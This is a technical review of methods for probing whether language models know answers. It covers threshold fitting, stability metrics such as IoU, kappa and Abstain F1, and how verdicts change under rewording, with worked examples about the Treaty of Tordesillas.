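# Probing what language models know in ways that survive rewording: methods, requirements and validation

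## How a probe decides whether a model knows an answer

A knowledge probe is a procedure for deciding whether a language model knows the answer to a question. The verdict is either acceptance, meaning that the model knows the answer and may give it, or rejection, meaning that the model lacks the knowledge to answer correctly (a knowledge gap) and should abstain. Many probes compute a score that should be higher the more likely the model is to know the answer, and reject when the score falls below a threshold. Some researchers use "probe" only for a small classifier that works on a model's internal numbers, but here the term also covers other methods, such as asking the model whether it is sure.

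Probes are needed because language models guess. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, reported in September 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 attempted an answer to 72.6% of the questions it did not get right on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Even so, its accuracy of 67.2% was the highest the company had measured. Another leading model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, guessed less often. It was tested on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision that dropped questions most models had mastered. Of the questions it did not get right, it answered only 4% incorrectly and gave partial answers or refusals to the rest.

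A system with a reliable probe could search for more information or abstain instead of guessing. Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024) built such a system in *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain*. It searched for a document only if the probe rejected a question, and abstained if the probe rejected the question again with the document provided. This cut the error rate by up to 56.6%.

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) introduced LAMA, an early test of what language models know, in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*. LAMA turns facts into sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and counts a fact as known if the model predicts the missing word. The researchers wrote one sentence template by hand for each type of fact, and found that for some types a different template gave better or worse results with the same model. They concluded that such a test measures only a lower bound on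 what the model knows. Scoring LAMA also requires the right answer to every question. Later probes are for questions whose answer nobody has at hand, though several of them need an answer key at an earlier stage.

### Six probes on one question

Feng and colleagues sorted eleven existing methods into four families: calibration, training, prompting and consistency. In *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025) chose six of these methods, at least one from each family, and tested how stable their verdicts are. One question can show how the six work. In which year did Spain and Portugal sign the Treaty of Tordesillas? A: 1479, B: 1494, C: 1506, D: 1529. Suppose the model answers B, which is correct. The scores and replies below are invented.

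The probe that needs the least computation uses token probability. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The prompt contains the question, the four options and an instruction to choose one. The model then assigns, say, 0.52 to "B", 0.27 to "C" and the remainder to other tokens. The score is the probability of the answer it gave, 0.52, and the probe rejects the answer if the score falls below the threshold. Because this is the probability of a letter rather than a date, it can reflect both the model's information about 1494 and a leaning towards the letter B or the second option in a list.

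To measure stated confidence, the probe sends a second prompt after the model has answered: "Provide the probability that your guess is correct." Zhao and colleagues' version requires the reply to be only a number between 0.0 and 1.0. If the model writes 0.9, the probe uses that as the score and compares it with a separate threshold. The score can differ from the 0.52 above because the model generates it as text, which need not match the probabilities it computes along the way. The method also depends on the model following the instruction. Feng and colleagues found that it worked poorly when the prompt included a long news article.

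Both of these probes are calibration methods. Confidence is well calibrated when it matches the rate of success, so that answers with a confidence of 0.7 are right 70% of the time. Calibration methods take some measure of confidence from the model and look for the cut-off that best separates right answers from wrong ones.

Methods in the training family learn a confidence score instead of using a ready-made one. As a model processes a prompt, it computes a long vector of numbers, called a hidden state, at each layer and word position. Feng and colleagues took the hidden state for a question and trained a small classifier to predict from it whether the model's answer would be right. The simplest such classifier multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability of acceptance. In this example, the probability might be 0.64.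 The probe accepts the answer if the probability is above one half. Because Feng and colleagues' classifier uses only the question as input, it can give a verdict before the model answers. Zhao and colleagues describe theirs as using both the hidden states and the model's prediction. Both classifiers require access to the model's hidden states, so Feng and colleagues could not apply theirs to ChatGPT.

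The two prompting probes need no score or fitting. In self-reflection, the model first answers B, and the prompt then continues with "The above answer is: A. True B. False". Choosing "False" counts as a rejection. The other probe follows the answer with "Do you need more information to answer this question? (Yes or No)" and counts "Yes" as a rejection. The two probes can disagree because self-reflection is about the answer, while the request for more information is about the question. A model could reply, without contradicting itself, that 1494 is true and that it needs more information, in which case self-reflection would accept the answer and the other probe would reject it.

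The last of the six adds a fifth option, "None of the above", to the question. The probe rejects if the model chooses this option and accepts if it chooses any other. Feng and colleagues place the method in the consistency family because they take choosing the new option as a sign that the model's original answer was not stable. The rule is rather lenient, since a model that switched from 1494 to 1506 when the fifth option appeared would still pass. Another method in the same family measures agreement more directly. It has the model work through the question several times and rejects if too small a share of the attempts end in the most common answer.

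Feng and colleagues also compared the families, using four sets of questions and three models that are now old (Mistral-7B, LLaMA2-70B and ChatGPT). They measured how often a method judged an answer correctly, either by accepting a right one or rejecting a wrong one. Calibration methods averaged 0.595, training methods 0.576, consistency methods 0.553 and prompting methods 0.475, where random guessing would score about 0.5. These averages hide large differences among the eleven methods, but they suggest that merely asking these models to judge themselves was a poor way to find gaps in their knowledge. Most of the stronger methods needed a set of questions with known answers for fitting, and a fit on one subject may not carry over to another.

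### Fitting the threshold

To fit a threshold, researchers set aside a development set of questions with known answers. Zhao and colleagues used 1,000 questions from each of two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and HellaSwag. MMLU covers academic subjects, and in HellaSwag the model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. The model answers every question, and the researchers record each answer's score and a correctness label, which marks the answer as right or wrong.

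The label records whether the model's output was correct. It is an imperfect proxy for whether the model knew the answer, which nobody can observe directly, because a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. Feng and colleagues considered defining a knowledge gap by what the training data lacked or by what the model's parameters fail to encode, but they chose output correctness because users deal with the output.

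Here is a development set of eight invented questions, in order of token probability:

| Score | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | wrong |

Feng and colleagues choose the threshold $p^*$ that makes the fewest mistakes on such a set. A mistake is either a right answer that the probe rejects or a wrong answer that it accepts:

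$$p^* = \arg\min_{p'} \Big[\, \#\{\text{right answers with score} < p'\} + \#\{\text{wrong answers with score} \geq p'\} \,\Big]$$

Accepting every answer results in three mistakes. A threshold of 0.4 results in two, because it rejects the wrong answer at 0.30 but accepts those at 0.58 and 0.80. A threshold of 0.6 also results in two, because it accepts the wrong answer at 0.80 and rejects the right one at 0.45. No threshold results in fewer. The development set therefore gives no reason to prefer 0.4 to 0.6, even though the answer about Tordesillas, which scored 0.52, passes at 0.4 and fails at 0.6.

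Shuffling the options in the development set can break the tie, even if all the scores stay the same. If the model now gets the question at 0.45 wrong, a threshold of 0.6 gives one mistake and 0.4 gives three. If the wrong answer at 0.58 becomes right instead, the counts are reversed. The verdict on Tordesillas therefore depends on which answer changed, even though the question about Tordesillas is the same. In a set of 1,000 questions, one changed answer matters far less, but a new order of options can change many answers at once.

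Thresholds can also end up at the extremes. Zhao and colleagues obtained some as high as 0.98, which rejected nearly every question, and others as low as 0.01, which accepted nearly every one. The formula allows this because always giving the same verdict can produce few errors. If a model gets 80% of the development questions wrong, a probe that rejects everything is mistaken only 20% of the time, and a mediocre score may have no threshold that does better. Feng and colleagues also report that calibration methods had trouble finding a good threshold where the model did badly on the task. Zhao and colleagues simply replaced any unreasonable threshold with 0.5.

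Researchers can judge a score without choosing a threshold. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. When the task is to tell right answers from wrong ones, AUROC is the chance that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one. The eight questions above have five right answers and three wrong ones, which makes 15 right-wrong pairs. The right answer scores higher in 11 of them, so the AUROC is 0.73. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A high AUROC shows that right answers mostly score above wrong ones, but a badly placed threshold can still produce wrong verdicts.

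### Where the wording enters

A perturbation is a change to the input that preserves the meaning of the question, such as a paraphrase, a typo, an extra space or a new order of options. In a probe with a fitted threshold, perturbing the development set can change the scores and correctness labels, and therefore the threshold. Perturbing the question under test can move its score across an unchanged threshold. The hidden-state classifier is vulnerable to both effects because it learns its weights from the same labels and takes as input a vector that the model computes from the exact text of the prompt.

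Probes without a fitted threshold still have a cut-off. When a model chooses between "True" and "False", it computes a probability for each, and at the low-randomness settings both research groups used, it nearly always produces the likelier one. The cut-off is therefore the point where the two probabilities are equal. If "True" has a probability of 0.51 and "False" has 0.49, a typo that shifts 0.02 from "True" to "False" reverses the verdict.

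The wording of the probe's own request can also affect the result. Zhao and colleagues tried prompts that open with a solved example to show the model the expected format. For the probe that asks whether further information is necessary, one example asks for the chemical symbol for water and gives the reply "No", meaning that none is necessary. The model can copy this reply, which the probe counts as an acceptance, even though the example adds nothing to what the model knows about treaties.

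## How often probes change their verdict when only the wording changes

Zhao and colleagues measured the stability of the six probes by running each one on a set of questions before and after making a small change to every question. They used six open models: Mistral-7B, OLMo-2-7B and four LLaMA 3 models with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. They drew 1,000 questions each from MMLU and HellaSwag for the comparison, in addition to the 1,000 development questions from each.

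Three of the changes imitate accidental differences in typing or in the order of a test's options. The researchers inserted extra spaces, put a typo in one word of the question, or shuffled the options so that the correct one always had a new letter. They made each of these changes three times with different random choices. For the fourth change, they put a solved question with an obvious answer, such as "What is 2+2?", before the real one, and they tried four such examples.

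### Counting changed verdicts

Let $A_1$ and $R_1$ be the questions that a probe accepts and rejects in the first run, and $A_2$ and $R_2$ those in the second. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of questions that received a given verdict in both runs by the number that received it in at least one:

$$\text{IoU}_{\text{acc}} = \frac{|A_1 \cap A_2|}{|A_1 \cup A_2|}, \qquad \text{IoU}_{\text{rej}} = \frac{|R_1 \cap R_2|}{|R_1 \cup R_2|}$$

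Zhao and colleagues' main score for same-method consistency, the combined IoU, is the harmonic mean of these two numbers, so it is low if either of them is low. They also report decision consistency, the share of all questions that received the same verdict in both runs:

$$\text{DecCons} = \frac{|A_1 \cap A_2| + |R_1 \cap R_2|}{\text{number of questions}}$$

Answer agreement describes the model rather than the probe. It is the share of questions, among those the probe accepted in both runs, to which the model gave the same answer both times.

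These measures can give opposite impressions of the same probe. Suppose a probe rejects 50 of 1,000 questions at random, and then does so again. On average, 2.5 questions are rejected both times and 97.5 at least once, so the rejection IoU is 0.026. But an average of 902.5 questions are accepted both times, so the decision consistency is 0.905, which on its own would suggest that the probe is stable. The combined IoU is 0.05.

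The agreement expected by chance depends on how often the probe rejects questions. A probe that rejects a random half of them has a decision consistency of 0.5 and a combined IoU of 0.33. A combined IoU of 0.3 is far better than chance for a probe that rejects 5% of questions, but slightly worse than chance for one that rejects 50%. Both measures need a chance baseline, which Zhao and colleagues do not provide.

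Cohen's kappa builds such a baseline into decision consistency. *MISHAP-Bench* (2026), a hallucination benchmark for audio models, uses it to compare two sets of two-way judgements. If a probe rejects a share $r_1$ of the questions in one run and $r_2$ in the other, the agreement expected by chance is

$$p_e = r_1 r_2 + (1-r_1)(1-r_2)$$

and, with $p_o$ for the agreement observed,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

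The random probe has an expected kappa of 0, whatever its rejection rate, and perfect agreement gives 1. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) argues for a similar correction when comparing language models, since two accurate models will often agree because both are right.

### Which changes matter most

This table shows the combined IoU on MMLU, averaged over Mistral-7B, LLaMA-8B and OLMo-7B:

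| Probe | Extra spaces | Typo | Shuffled options | Solved example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Stated confidence | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Hidden-state classifier | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| None of the above | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| More information | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| Self-reflection | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

Shuffling the options generally lowered the scores more than adding spaces or typos did. Across these three changes, scores for individual models ranged from 0.27 (the none-of-the-above probe on OLMo with shuffled options) to 0.86 (the request for more information on LLaMA-8B with extra spaces).

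The solved example had the largest effect on five of the six probes, all except token probability. On Mistral, the probe that requests more information rejected 140 of the 1,000 original questions, but only between 1 and 10 after a solved example. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the model copied the "No" in the example. Token probability had a combined IoU of 0.97 on Mistral, the highest in the MMLU results, but the model gave the same answer to only 68% of the questions that this probe accepted both times. Where the two answers differed, at least one was wrong and the probe had accepted both, so a very consistent probe can still miss that the model is guessing.

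Correcting for chance changes the ranking of the probes. The next table gives results for Mistral on MMLU with shuffled options. The last two columns are approximate values calculated from the published rejection rates and IoU values.

| Probe | Rejected originally | Combined IoU | Decision consistency | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 23% | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
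| Stated confidence | 50% | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Hidden-state classifier | 63% | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| None of the above | 6% | 0.39 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.35 |
| More information | 14% | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Self-reflection | 49% | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.26 |

The none-of-the-above probe has the highest decision consistency, but mostly because it rejects few questions. It rejected 62 of the original questions and about 57 of the shuffled ones, but only about 24 in both versions. Stated confidence changed its verdict far more often but has a much higher kappa. Self-reflection has a higher combined IoU than the none-of-the-above probe but a lower kappa, because a probe that rejects half the questions would reach a combined IoU of 0.33 by chance. Even the best kappa in the table, 0.56, is rather low for a change that leaves the question and all its options the same.

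Zhao and colleagues report near-zero variance between random choices, and conclude that the instability does not depend on where a space or typo falls or on which solved example comes first. This holds for most probes, but not for stated confidence on LLaMA-8B. That probe rejected 32% of the original MMLU questions. With extra spaces, it rejected 8% in two of the three runs and 32% in the third. The published variance of its combined IoU is 0.055, which is a standard deviation of 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. (One table labels these figures standard deviations, but only a variance fits the rejection rates.) Moving the spaces could therefore change this probe's verdict on about a quarter of the questions.

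Many of the scores on HellaSwag are lower still. With shuffled options, stated confidence on Mistral had a combined IoU of 0.05, and the hidden-state classifier had 0.10. But some of the lowest scores come from probes that hardly changed their verdicts. On LLaMA-70B, stated confidence accepted practically every question, with or without spaces, typos or shuffling. Its acceptance IoU was at least 0.999, but its rejection IoU was 0, so the harmonic mean of the two was also 0. Such a probe is stable but useless for finding gaps in what the model knows. A few other HellaSwag rows contain zeros for every measure. These are more likely to be missing results than real scores, which would mean that every verdict flipped.

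### Did the model give the same answer?

When extra spaces or a typo were added, Mistral and LLaMA-8B gave the same answer to between 85% and 99% of the MMLU questions that a probe accepted both times. When the options were shuffled, they gave the same answer less often, 53% to 73% of the time for Mistral and 70% to 82% for LLaMA-8B. OLMo did so only 10% to 26% of the time, depending on the probe. A model that picked options at random would give the same answer 25% of the time, so 10% is hard to explain as instability.

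More likely, the calculation compared letters instead of the options they stood for. Shuffling always moved the correct option, so a model that correctly chose "1494" both times might have answered B in the first run and D in the second, which would count as a disagreement. Models that answered more questions correctly would therefore show lower agreement.

The results for LLaMA-3B on MMLU also suggest that answer agreement was not calculated the same way throughout. With shuffled options, agreement was 0.18 for token probability but 0.80 for the none-of-the-above probe. Both probes accepted about nine in ten questions, so they must have accepted mostly the same ones, and the extra option in one of the prompts is unlikely to explain so large a gap. OLMo's agreement on HellaSwag, at 0.56 to 0.79, also appears to have been calculated by comparing the contents of the answers. The low figures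 are therefore poor evidence that the models changed their answers.

*SecJev* (2026) tested models built for computer security decisions, reordering the answer options and mapping each letter back to its content before comparing answers. The models gave the same answer after reordering in 97.4% to 98.8% of cases. These were specialized models tested on tasks they had been trained for, so the figures can't be used to estimate how OLMo would have scored.

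### Different probes on the same questions

Zhao and colleagues also compared different probes' verdicts on the same model and prompts. They used decision consistency because the combined IoU was often near zero in these comparisons. Their most striking result was for Mistral on HellaSwag, where stated confidence and the none-of-the-above probe agreed on 7% of questions. The same two probes agreed on 54% of MMLU questions.

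The 7% agreement is weak evidence of how the probes judged individual questions. Stated confidence rejected 99.4% of the HellaSwag questions, and the none-of-the-above probe rejected 6.8%. Any two probes with these rates must agree on between 6.2% and 7.4% of questions, so agreement would be about 7% even if each probe had picked its few exceptions at random. The result does show that two published methods can give opposite pictures of how much a model knows, which matters to anyone choosing between them.

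High agreement between methods can also be uninformative. On the same questions, stated confidence and the hidden-state classifier agreed 98% of the time, as expected by chance when both reject about 99%. The none-of-the-above probe and the request for more information agreed 88% of the time, which is also the level expected by chance. Zhao and colleagues found that these two agreed more than other pairs across their experiments, and suggested that they pick up a related signal. Here, both rarely reject anything, which is enough to explain their agreement.

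Probes with moderate rejection rates give better evidence of a real conflict. On MMLU with Mistral, token probability and stated confidence agreed on 59% of questions, stated confidence and self-reflection on 54%, and token probability and self-reflection on 53%. Chance would give about 50% for each pair, so the kappas are roughly 0.18, 0.08 and 0.05. One probe's verdict is therefore almost no help in predicting another's, even though the probes are supposed to measure the same thing.

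For comparison, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026) reports kappas of 0.56 to 0.65 between different models on which questions they cannot answer. The comparison is loose because that study used other questions and judged each model by five sampled answers. Still, agreement was much higher among its three models than among three probes of a single model.

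### Larger models and extreme thresholds

One might expect probes to become steadier as models grow, because larger models are generally less sensitive to wording. Across the four LLaMA models, Zhao and colleagues found no such rule. The combined IoU on MMLU, averaged over the four changes, was as follows:

| Probe | 1B | 3B | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
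| Stated confidence | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| None of the above | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| More information | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Self-reflection | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

Token probability came closest to improving steadily with model size. When only the options were shuffled, its score rose with each larger model, from 0.41 to 0.44, 0.59 and 0.70. The trend remains after correcting for chance, with kappa rising from about 0.3 for the smallest model to about 0.7 for the largest. Better models did not always score higher on the other probes. Agreement between methods did not generally improve either. Self-reflection agreed with the other probes on only about half the questions, even for LLaMA-70B.

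Extreme thresholds account for some of the worst scores. For stated confidence on Mistral and HellaSwag, the researchers published results with and without their rule of overriding such thresholds with 0.5:

| Change | Combined IoU, fitted threshold | Combined IoU, with override | Decision consistency, fitted threshold | Decision consistency, with override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra spaces | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
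| Shuffled options | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Typo | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Solved example | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.93 | 0.80 |

Whether the override helped depends on the measure. Decision consistency fell for three of the four changes, because the original threshold had rejected nearly everything in both runs, which left little room for disagreement. By kappa, the override did better, with a rise from about 0.04 to about 0.4 when options were shuffled. But the rule does not make the probe accurate. A stated confidence of 0.5 has no special meaning if the model routinely overstates its confidence, and Zhao and colleagues tested the rule only for consistency.

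### Why Abstain F1 hides the changes

Researchers commonly judge these probes by Abstain F1, which treats every wrong answer as a knowledge gap. Precision is the share of rejected answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the probe rejects. If $W$ answers are wrong, the probe rejects $R$, and $C$ of the rejected answers are wrong, their harmonic mean is

$$F_1 = \frac{2C}{R + W}$$

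The formula uses only totals, so a probe can reject a completely different set of questions in the second run and keep the same score, provided that the number of rejected questions and the number of those that are wrong stay the same.

For Mistral on MMLU, Zhao and colleagues averaged Abstain F1 over the runs with added spaces, typos and shuffled options. The score stayed at 0.47 for token probability and 0.50 for self-reflection, and went from 0.65 to 0.64 for stated confidence. But the self-reflection verdict changed on 37% of the questions when the options were shuffled.

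Self-reflection also shows that a probe's F1 can stay steady even when the probe does little better than chance. Mistral got about half the MMLU questions wrong, and self-reflection rejected about half of its answers. Rejecting answers by coin toss would give an expected precision, recall and F1 of about 0.5. Tossing again would reverse about half the verdicts but leave the expected F1 unchanged. Self-reflection had a precision of 0.51 and a recall of 0.50, so it barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

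Rejecting every question would score even higher, so abstain F1 needs its own baseline. When half the answers are wrong, this strategy has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67, slightly above the best original score in this set, 0.65 for stated confidence. On HellaSwag, stated confidence reached an F1 of 0.77 by rejecting 99.4% of the questions.

Abstain F1 sometimes changes too. For stated confidence on LLaMA-8B, it was 0.51 on the original MMLU questions and 0.26, 0.26 and 0.50 in the three runs with extra spaces, following the jumps in the rejection rate. On Mistral, solved examples lowered the average for the same probe from 0.65 to 0.56, but the drop came from a single example that gave 0.30, while the other three gave between 0.62 and 0.67. Abstain F1 is much more sensitive to changes in how many questions a probe rejects than to changes in which ones it rejects.

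Accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) calls this "accuracy blindness" in a study of quantization, which stores a model's parameters with fewer digits to save memory. If the original and compressed models each answer 70% of questions correctly, the share that both get right can be anywhere from 40% to 70%. In a milder case, from *SecJev*, paraphrasing lowered the models' accuracy by less than one percentage point, but between 15 and 38 of 1,400 answers went from right to wrong. Other answers must have gone from wrong to right, offsetting most of the loss.

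The remedy is to track each question across its different wordings. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) does this for models' answers, reporting how often paraphrasing makes a right answer wrong and how often it makes a wrong answer right. Similar flip rates could be reported for probes by measuring how often paraphrasing changes acceptance to rejection and how often it changes rejection to acceptance.

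### How far the results carry

Some of the flips that Zhao and colleagues counted might have occurred without any change to the questions, because the models generated text with a little randomness. None of the published comparisons reruns the original prompt unchanged, so they do not show how much of the instability came from the wording. The randomness probably has little effect on most questions, but it should matter most for those near a cut-off, which a typo can also flip.

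The solved example also differs from a typo because it shows the model how to respond to the probe. In the prompt for stated confidence, for instance, the example gives the reply "1.0". A perfect probe would still ignore the example, but Mistral's combined IoU of 0.04 for the request for more information doesn't mean that this probe is that sensitive to surface form. The results for spaces, typos and shuffled options are better evidence of sensitivity to surface form, and they are less extreme.

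All the questions were multiple choice, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation. Shuffling, the most damaging of the three smaller changes, has no counterpart when a model writes its answer freely. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the largest had 70 billion parameters, so the exact figures should not be applied to the leading models of late 2026.

Evidence from other settings suggests that the broader problem persists, although it involves larger changes to the prompt. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions without answer options. The model abstained on 72% of the questions when the prompt urged caution and on 35% when it did not. But under both prompts, all the models in the paper abstained more often on questions they would get wrong than on those they would get right.

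*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) found comparable swings in newer open models. When a user insisted on a claim and the evidence supplied was neutral, abstention rose by 41 percentage points for gpt-oss and 21 for Qwen3.5, but hardly changed for Gemma. A confident earlier statement by the assistant lowered Gemma's abstention by 32 points. Nemotron almost never abstained under any framing. An insistent user changes what the model is being asked to do, so some of these shifts may be reasonable, unlike shifts caused by an extra space.

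## What "the model knows" means when a question has many wordings

Suppose a model is likely to give the right date for the Treaty of Tordesillas under two wordings of the question and a wrong date under a third. Researchers have published several definitions of knowledge that differ on whether this model knows the date, so a probe's result can be right or wrong only relative to one of them.

In this invented version of the case, the model writes its answer freely instead of choosing a letter. The table shows the probability of the right date, 1494, and of two wrong ones.

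| Wording | 1494 | 1479 | 1506 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In which year did Spain and Portugal sign the Treaty of Tordesillas? | 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| When did Spain and Portugal agree the Treaty of Tordesillas? | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| What year does the Treaty of Tordesillas date from? | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.08 |

### Some wordings or all of them

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models*, sort facts by whether the model can answer under every wording, some wordings or none. Let $Q$ be the set of all wordings of a question, $P(a \mid q)$ the probability that the model gives the right answer $a$ to the wording $q$, and $\epsilon$ a threshold above 0.5. A fact is

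- prompt-agnostic if $P(a \mid q) > \epsilon$ for every $q$ in $Q$,
- unanswerable if $P(a \mid q) < \epsilon$ for every $q$ in $Q$,
- prompt-sensitive in all other cases.

Both prompt-agnostic and prompt-sensitive facts count as known, so one successful wording is enough for a fact to count. At a threshold of 0.6 or 0.8, the date of the treaty is prompt-sensitive and therefore known, but at 0.95 it is unanswerable because no wording reaches the threshold.

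The published formula also requires every accepted form of the answer to pass the threshold. Many facts cannot meet this requirement as written, because "NYC" and "New York City" cannot both have more than half the probability. Yin and colleagues instead accept any correct form in their experiments.

Models score much higher when a fact counts as known if at least one wording elicits it. Yin and colleagues tested LLaMA2 on ParaRel, a collection of facts with several sentence templates for each. The model produced 34% of the facts when one template was picked at random, but at least one template worked for 55%. The lenient rule also lets in more errors. On a set of deliberately false "facts", the share that the model completed as written rose from 1.3% to 3.3%. Yin and colleagues also use an algorithm to search for wordings that work beyond the ready-made templates.

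Nobody can try every wording, so *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, distinguishes all possible wordings from the limited set that researchers try. It calls a fact prompt-agnostic if every wording in the limited set works. A fact is prompt-sensitive if a wording in that set fails but some possible wording works, and unknown to the model if no possible wording works. A researcher who tried only the two wordings with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 would call the date of the treaty prompt-agnostic. One who tried only the wording with a probability of 0.2 could not tell whether the date was prompt-sensitive or unknown. Trials can show that some wording works or that some wording fails, but no number of them can show that every possible wording would work or that none would.

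The number of wordings tested also affects how much a model appears to know. Suppose a model has a probability of 0.8 of answering each wording correctly, independently of the others. The chance that it answers all of them correctly is 51% for three wordings and 11% for ten, while the chance that it answers at least one of three correctly is over 99%. In practice the answers are not independent, so the differences would be smaller, but studies that use different numbers of wordings are still hard to compare.

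Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, use "knows" in a much stricter sense than Yin and colleagues. They ask four questions about each fact and sample eight responses to each question. A model knows the fact only if more than half of its gradable responses to each of the four questions are right. Two questions ask about the fact in one direction and two in the reverse direction. For example, one pair might ask which bassist formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again, and the other pair which band Bobby Paterson formed with them. In each pair, one question is worded much like the Wikipedia text and the other is more conversational.

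They use "encodes" for a weaker condition. A model encodes a fact if it can usually supply that fact in at least one of two tasks that begin with the Wikipedia passage leading up to it. If the three wordings in the table were the test questions, the model would most likely not know the treaty's date by this standard, although Yin and colleagues would count the date as known.

GPT-5 and Gemini-3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but when they answered without reasoning first, they failed to recall 26% to 34%. Rewording probably explains little of this gap. In 104 statistical tests, Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between the distributions of scores under the two phrasings. Even if the distributions are equal, individual facts could succeed under one phrasing and fail under the other, just as verdicts can change while Abstain F1 stays steady. The direction of the question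 clearly mattered, since GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones. Reversing a question changes its answer, so it is not a perturbation, and this definition therefore requires more than stability under rewording.

Sampling can also change the result, even when the wording stays the same. If a model gives the right answer with a probability of 0.7, then in about 19% of sets of eight responses, no more than half will be correct.

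### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

The definitions so far depend on how likely the model is to produce the right answer. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, instead define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above plausible wrong ones. They start with a scoring function $S(q,a)$, which uses information from the model to rate an answer $a$ to a wording $q$. For each wording, they form every possible pair of a right answer $a$ and a wrong answer $\tilde{a}$, and calculate the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher:

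$$K_q = \frac{\#\{(a,\tilde{a}) : S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde{a})\}}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

The degree of knowledge $K$ is the average of $K_q$ over all wordings:

$$K = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} K_q$$

A model has perfect knowledge ($K^* = 1$) when $K = 1$, meaning that every right answer outranks every wrong one under every wording. Otherwise, $K^* = 0$.

In the treaty example, there are two pairs for each wording: 1494 against 1479, and 1494 against 1506. With token probability as the score, 1494 wins both pairs under the wordings where its probability is 0.9 or 0.7. Under the remaining wording it beats 1506 but loses to 1479, so

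$$K = \frac{1 + 1 + 0.5}{3} \approx 0.83$$

and the model does not have perfect knowledge.

This calculation doesn't take confidence into account. If 1494 had a probability of only 0.2 under every wording and each wrong date had less, the model would count as having perfect knowledge of a fact that Yin and colleagues call unanswerable. But if the right answer has only one accepted form and the score is token probability, a prompt-agnostic fact always meets the standard for perfect knowledge, because an answer with more than half of the probability must outrank every other answer.

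$K$ resembles AUROC, but it only compares answers to the same question. A score that gives 0.9 to every answer to an easy question and 0.2 to every answer to a hard one could predict errors well enough to have a high AUROC, because the model gets more of the easy questions right. But its $K$ would be 0, because it gives every answer to the same question the same score and so can't help identify the right one.

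### Degrees of knowledge

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, sort facts into four grades instead of two. They gave the PaLM 2-S model each question in ten prompts, each with four randomly chosen solved examples. For every prompt they recorded the greedy answer, which the model produces by taking the likeliest token at each step, and 16 answers sampled with some randomness. The categories are as follows:

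| Category | Correct greedy answers | Correct sampled answers | Share of questions | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All 10 | Any number | 24% | 98.0% |
| MaybeKnown | 1 to 9 | Any number | 23% | 67.6% |
| WeaklyKnown | None | At least 1 of 160 | 17% | 14.1% |
| Unknown | None | None | 36% | 1.8% |

Only the solved examples changed, not the wording of the question, so the grades do not measure stability under paraphrase. But the method extends easily to different wordings. If the three wordings of the treaty question replaced the ten prompts, the greedy answer would be right for two and wrong for one, which would make the date MaybeKnown.

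WeaklyKnown is the least convincing category, since one lucky guess in 160 attempts is enough to put a question in it. One of the published examples asks what kind of work Scott McGrew does. The greedy answers included "film director" and "actor", and the samples included "musician" and the correct "journalist". A model that ran through common occupations would also produce the correct answer. *Inside-Out* leaves out questions about occupations for this reason. The opposite error is also possible, because an answer with a 1% chance at each draw has a 20% chance of never appearing in 160 draws.

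The researchers checked the grades indirectly by fine-tuning the model on a natural mixture of the four categories and testing it on separate questions. The last column of the table shows the results when they stopped training at the point of best performance on a development set. Accuracy followed the order of the categories, which is good evidence that the grades capture a lasting difference between facts. However, the check is not an independent measure of knowledge, because both it and the grades rely on correct answers.

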